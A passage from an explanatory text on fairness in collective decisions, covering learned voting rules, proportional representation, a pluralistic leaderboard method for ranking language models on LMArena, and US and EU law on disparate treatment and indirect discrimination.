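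They also trained classifiers to act as voting rules. When the fairest alternative differed from the Condorcet winner, they labelled the Condorcet winner as correct with probability β and the fairest alternative as correct otherwise, so raising β favours efficiency over fairness. In their simulations, no rule designed purely for efficiency or purely for fairness beat the learned rules on both measures.

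Even the fairest rule can't guarantee much when the groups are close in size and want opposite things. If there are only two alternatives, one group has to lose. Applying these rules also requires knowing each voter's group, which raises privacy concerns, so Mohsin and colleagues studied adding random noise to the votes. They found that moderate privacy reduces fairness and efficiency only slightly.

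### Proportional representation

When there are several decisions to make or seats to fill, a rule can protect minorities without data on who belongs to them. Proportional representation gives groups of voters with similar preferences influence in proportion to their size. It can satisfy full anonymity because the ballots alone are enough to identify these groups. In the vote on ten issues, for instance, an anonymous rule that decided all ten together could give the minority its preferred outcome on four, although it would need some way to choose which four.

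*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two language models without knowing which models wrote them. LMArena fits a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons and publishes a single ranking.

Suppose that 60% of users rank six models *abcdef* and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order, *fedcba*. The Bradley–Terry ranking is *abcdef*, so someone who tries only the top three never sees a model that the 40% like. The paper gives another set of users with the same overall pairwise results, but everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*, so the same top three works well for them. A method that uses only the overall pairwise results can't distinguish the two populations, so the leaderboard has to collect several comparisons from each user.

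Haghtalab and colleagues use a condition called local stability. A list of k models is locally stable if at most 1/k of users prefer any given model outside the list to every model on it. In the first population, 40% of users prefer *f* to all of *a*, *b* and *c*, which is more than a third, so the top three are not locally stable. Replacing *c* with *f* makes the list locally stable.

To test this on more realistic preferences, the researchers simulated users whose rankings of 20 models clustered around LMArena's rankings for different kinds of prompt. The Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability for the top five when users within a cluster were fairly similar, and for both the top four and the top five when they were very similar. Both of the paper's methods satisfied local stability for lists of every length.

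The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. For a single list of k models, it allows up to about 16/k of users to prefer an outside model, so it guarantees nothing unless the list has more than 16 models. Local stability also protects only groups that are large enough and agree on a model. Haghtalab and colleagues leave full proportional representation, in which larger groups are entitled to more places, for future work.

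### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination law also distinguishes between how a decision treats a person and how it affects a group. In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. If changing only the race on an application changes the decision, that is evidence of disparate treatment. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice has much worse results for one group. Comparing outcome rates across groups can reveal this.

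Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact in employment. An employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, although applicants can still win if the employer refuses to adopt a less harmful alternative. The exceptions for disparate treatment are narrower. An employer can occasionally treat sex, religion or national origin as a genuine qualification for a job, but not race.

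In the hiring example, the single cut-off gave one group half the selection rate of the other. Guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 treated a ratio below four fifths as a warning sign, so the company might have to show that its scores predict performance. Separate cut-offs would close the gap, but a 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment-related tests.

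US policy has since moved further towards ignoring group membership. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Wang and colleagues see this as part of a wider legal trend, but note that it doesn't necessarily prohibit algorithms that take group differences into account. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Applicants could still sue under Title VII, which the order didn't repeal.

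EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than someone else is or would be treated in a comparable situation. This is close to a swap test, but someone still has to decide which situations are comparable. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The directive also allows genuine occupational requirements and lets member states take measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to origin.

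A true fact about a group doesn't always justify treating its members differently. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on accurate statistics. A chatbot that reports different accident rates for men and women may be correct, but an EU insurer can't use a customer's sex to set their premium.
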